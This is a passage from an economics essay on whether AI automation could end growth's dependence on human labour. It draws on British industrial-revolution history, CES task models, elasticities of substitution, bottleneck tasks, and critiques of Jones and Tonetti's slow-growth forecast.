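Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated a growth model from centuries of British data. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population fell. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45 percent, which in medieval times would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but wages stagnated instead. Wages then grew more in 60 years than in the previous 200. If land had remained as important, rents should have risen sharply, but they stayed almost flat, probably because coal and steam engines replaced firewood and other products of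 the land, and coal mines take up little space.

Optimists argue that an AI sector, meaning everything that AI systems do with or without robots, could end the economy's dependence on labour in the same way. The sector would have to become most of the economy and need very little labour anywhere in its supply chain.

The second condition matters because labour limits how fast such a sector can grow. Suppose its workforce is constant, labour's share of its costs is ℓ, and it can produce more of everything else it uses. If capital grows as fast as output and productivity grows at a rate of a, output growth is

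$$g=a+(1-\ell)g\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad g=\frac{a}{\ell}$$

With productivity growth of 1 percent a year, the sector grows by 1.7 percent a year if labour's share is 60 percent, 5 percent if it is 20 percent, and 20 percent if it is 5 percent. The formula assumes labour's share stays constant as the sector expands. If workers and machines are complements within the supply chain, labour's share will rise as machines become plentiful, and growth will slow.

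An AI company's accounts understate how much labour it depends on. For example, a company might spend $15 of every $100 of revenue on staff, $60 on chips and data centres, and $10 on electricity, and keep $15 as profit. If wages make up 40 percent of the cost of the chips and data centres and 30 percent of the cost of the electricity, labour's full share of revenue is 42 percent, almost three times the share the company pays its own staff.

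Even a sector that needs no labour may not dominate the economy. Suppose AI goods start at 10 percent of spending, their output grows by 20 percent a year, and all other output grows by 1 percent. After 20 years, their share of spending is below half a percent if the elasticity between the two kinds of goods is 0.5, still 10 percent if it is 1, 38 percent if it is 2, and just over half if it is 3. The historical argument therefore still depends on an elasticity, but between goods instead of tasks. Coal and firewood were close substitutes because both provide heat, but accounting and nursing serve different needs.

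A high elasticity may not be enough either. Otojanov, in *Energy Transitions, Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*, treats Britain's take-off as a direct result of the switch from wood to coal, and argues that the difference in their costs steered innovation. But Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017), in *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*, found that an industrial revolution was not inevitable if goods made with wood and coal were sufficiently close substitutes. Innovation can follow whichever sector is already larger, so an economy with plenty of wood may keep improving its use of wood. Scarcer wood makes a revolution more likely. By analogy, expensive labour should encourage firms to invest in automation.

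To test the argument, researchers would have to measure labour's share at each stage of AI production, from software and chip design to chip factories, their equipment, data centre construction and power. They would also have to check whether that share falls as the industry grows. Different teams could study different stages using present-day data, without predicting AI's future abilities. Researchers would also need data on AI's share of the whole economy and evidence on how spending responds when AI services become cheaper. Labour's share of total income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s, whereas land became much less important after 1750.

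### New tasks and groups of tasks

Most task models have a fixed list of tasks, and the effect of adding one depends on σ. In Jones and Tonetti's version of the function, without the weights of one half, two workers who divide their time equally among the tasks show the difference. If σ is 0.5, output falls from 0.5 to 0.22 when a third task becomes necessary. If σ is 2, adding a third task raises output from 4 to 6, because variety is then valuable in itself.

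Jones and Tonetti avoid the problem by treating new methods as new procedures for old tasks, which has the same effect as making labour or capital more productive at those tasks. They also assume that an automated task never returns to people. This assumption fits ploughing but is less convincing for customer service, where software may answer the routine questions and create new work for the people who handle its mistakes.

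Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, instead treat new tasks as a separate kind of technology, which reorganises production or divides work more finely. They compared 500 groups of US workers from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its relative wages fell by 12 percent. Gaining 10 percent more new tasks raised its relative wages by 8.5 percent. These figures are differences between groups and don't measure the effect on total output.

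New tasks can also slow net automation. Suppose machines take over 4 percent of human tasks a year while people replace obsolete tasks with new ones equal to 2 percent. The human share of tasks then shrinks by about 2 percent a year. At σ = 0.5, with abundant AI labour and free movement of workers, automation contributes 4 percentage points to growth instead of 8. But firms would adopt the new tasks only if they were worthwhile, so higher productivity would offset part of the lost growth.

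Jones and Tonetti also tried adding a second CES function on top of the first, so that people could invent new goods that require new tasks. They say it made the model much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. But nesting can change the predictions a lot when the two levels have different elasticities.

In a hypothetical economy, accounting and construction are equally large industries, each with two equally important tasks and a σ of 0.3 between the two tasks. Workers displaced by AI don't move to other tasks. If AI makes one task in each industry unlimited, total output rises by 35 percent, whatever the elasticity between the industries. If it makes both accounting tasks unlimited instead, output doubles when the elasticity between the industries is 0.5, and has no ceiling when it is 1 or more. A model with a single σ of 0.3 would give 35 percent in both cases, because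 half of the economy's tasks are automated either way.

Predicting output in a nested model therefore requires knowing which tasks AI can do, as well as the share that is automated. This makes the model more realistic, but every level needs its own elasticity, and small errors can have large effects. At an elasticity of 0.9, the value Baqaee and Farhi use for consumers, a thousandfold increase in accounting raises output about 17-fold, and unlimited accounting raises it 512-fold.

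### Essential tasks and valued tasks

People may go on doing a task forever without holding back growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck tasks from supplementary ones. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. A task is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo suggests that energy production, logistics and science might be bottlenecks, and that crafts, hospitality and judicial work might be supplementary.

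A CES function has no room for supplementary work unless tasks are perfect substitutes. With equal weights, the value of another unit of task i is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{Y}{Y_i}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

If output grows while the amount of the task stays fixed, this value rises without limit at any finite σ. When σ is above 1, the task doesn't limit output, but people would still pay ever more for it. Using a CES function with σ below 1 therefore means assuming that every human task is essential, even those that customers merely like to have.

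Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, describe a function without this restriction:

$$1=\sum_i G\!\left(\frac{Y_i}{Y}\right)$$

G is an increasing, concave function that equals 0 at zero, equals 1 at one, and has a finite slope at zero. With this G, tasks are imperfect substitutes, but none is indispensable. If one task grows without limit and the others stay fixed, the other terms shrink to zero and output grows in step with the plentiful task. The finite slope caps what anyone will pay for a scarce task.

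Technical limits are the most direct reason why an essential task might stay human. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers tasks that require physical skill. People keep some of these tasks if computing power is limited and automation is expensive enough. If computing power grows without limit, people remain necessary only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, and Restrepo assumes that no such task exists. Even if that assumption is correct, the transition may be slow. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, even if the cost of computer vision halves every year, people will remain cheaper for decades at some tasks it can already do. In a forecast of the 2030s, a task that is too expensive to automate until 2060 is as much of a bottleneck as one that can never be automated.

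The law can keep people doing a task that AI could do. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists liability, along with the costs of verification, quality control and integration, among the reasons firms may not replace workers even when AI is capable enough. If a doctor must sign every diagnosis, the signature is essential as long as the law stands. But one doctor might sign 20 diagnoses a day or 500, depending on how closely the law requires them to review each one. Legislators can also change the rule, so the law is a weak basis for assuming that people will always do a task.

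Customers may also prefer human workers. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but weaker for sport, where Thompson and colleagues point out that spectators pay partly for human struggle and achievement. Sport could therefore remain human forever, but an economy can produce more food, energy and machines without more football matches. Sport would slow growth in measured output only if people spent a large part of their new wealth on it.

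### Two critiques of Jones and Tonetti

Two critics of Jones and Tonetti's slow-growth forecast mostly do not dispute σ. Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to an earlier draft with five suggestions for the model.

Three of them concern the speed of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas Coey expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. In its model, when tasks are complements, firms put more capital into the tasks for which they have little data, and automation keeps expanding. A low σ would then hold back output but also direct investment to the tasks where it helps most.

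Coey also notes that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that specifically improves AI. And he doubts that the parameters of research will stay the same once scientists use AI. Jones and Tonetti set φ, which measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones, at −2. If AI raised it to −1, their index of increasing returns would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 in the business-sector version, and the model would predict a singularity instead of steady long-run growth. The singularity could still take many decades to arrive, as their January draft showed.

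His fourth suggestion is to add digital workers, which investors could accumulate like machines. Here he again questions the speed of automation, and also whether any tasks would stay human permanently if digital workers can eventually do everything. The fifth is to let people and machines work on a bottleneck task together. This changes Jones and Tonetti's assumption that people improve at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, rather than their assumptions about σ or automation. If AI tools raised that rate to 2.5 percent, long-run growth in output per worker would be 2 percentage points higher even if machines took over no additional tasks. Coey offers no estimates for any of the five, and admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

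Another critic, who heard Jones present the work, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the talk's fastest scenario. The critic expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are no longer human. Dementia care or sport might stay human, but on this view neither is necessary for growth. The critic therefore disputes how fast automation will happen and whether any essential tasks will stay human permanently, but not the value of σ.

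The same critic blames Jones's slow growth almost entirely on the low elasticity. Jones and Tonetti's simulations contradict this, since the slow and fast versions both set σ to 0.3 and differ in how fast machines improve. The critic is right that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could hardly show the effects of recent AI. But the main evidence for fast automation is METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer, and the critic's claim that robots will follow the same pattern is a prediction. If robots take 15 years longer than the critic predicts, human work will still limit growth in 2040, and σ will determine by how much.
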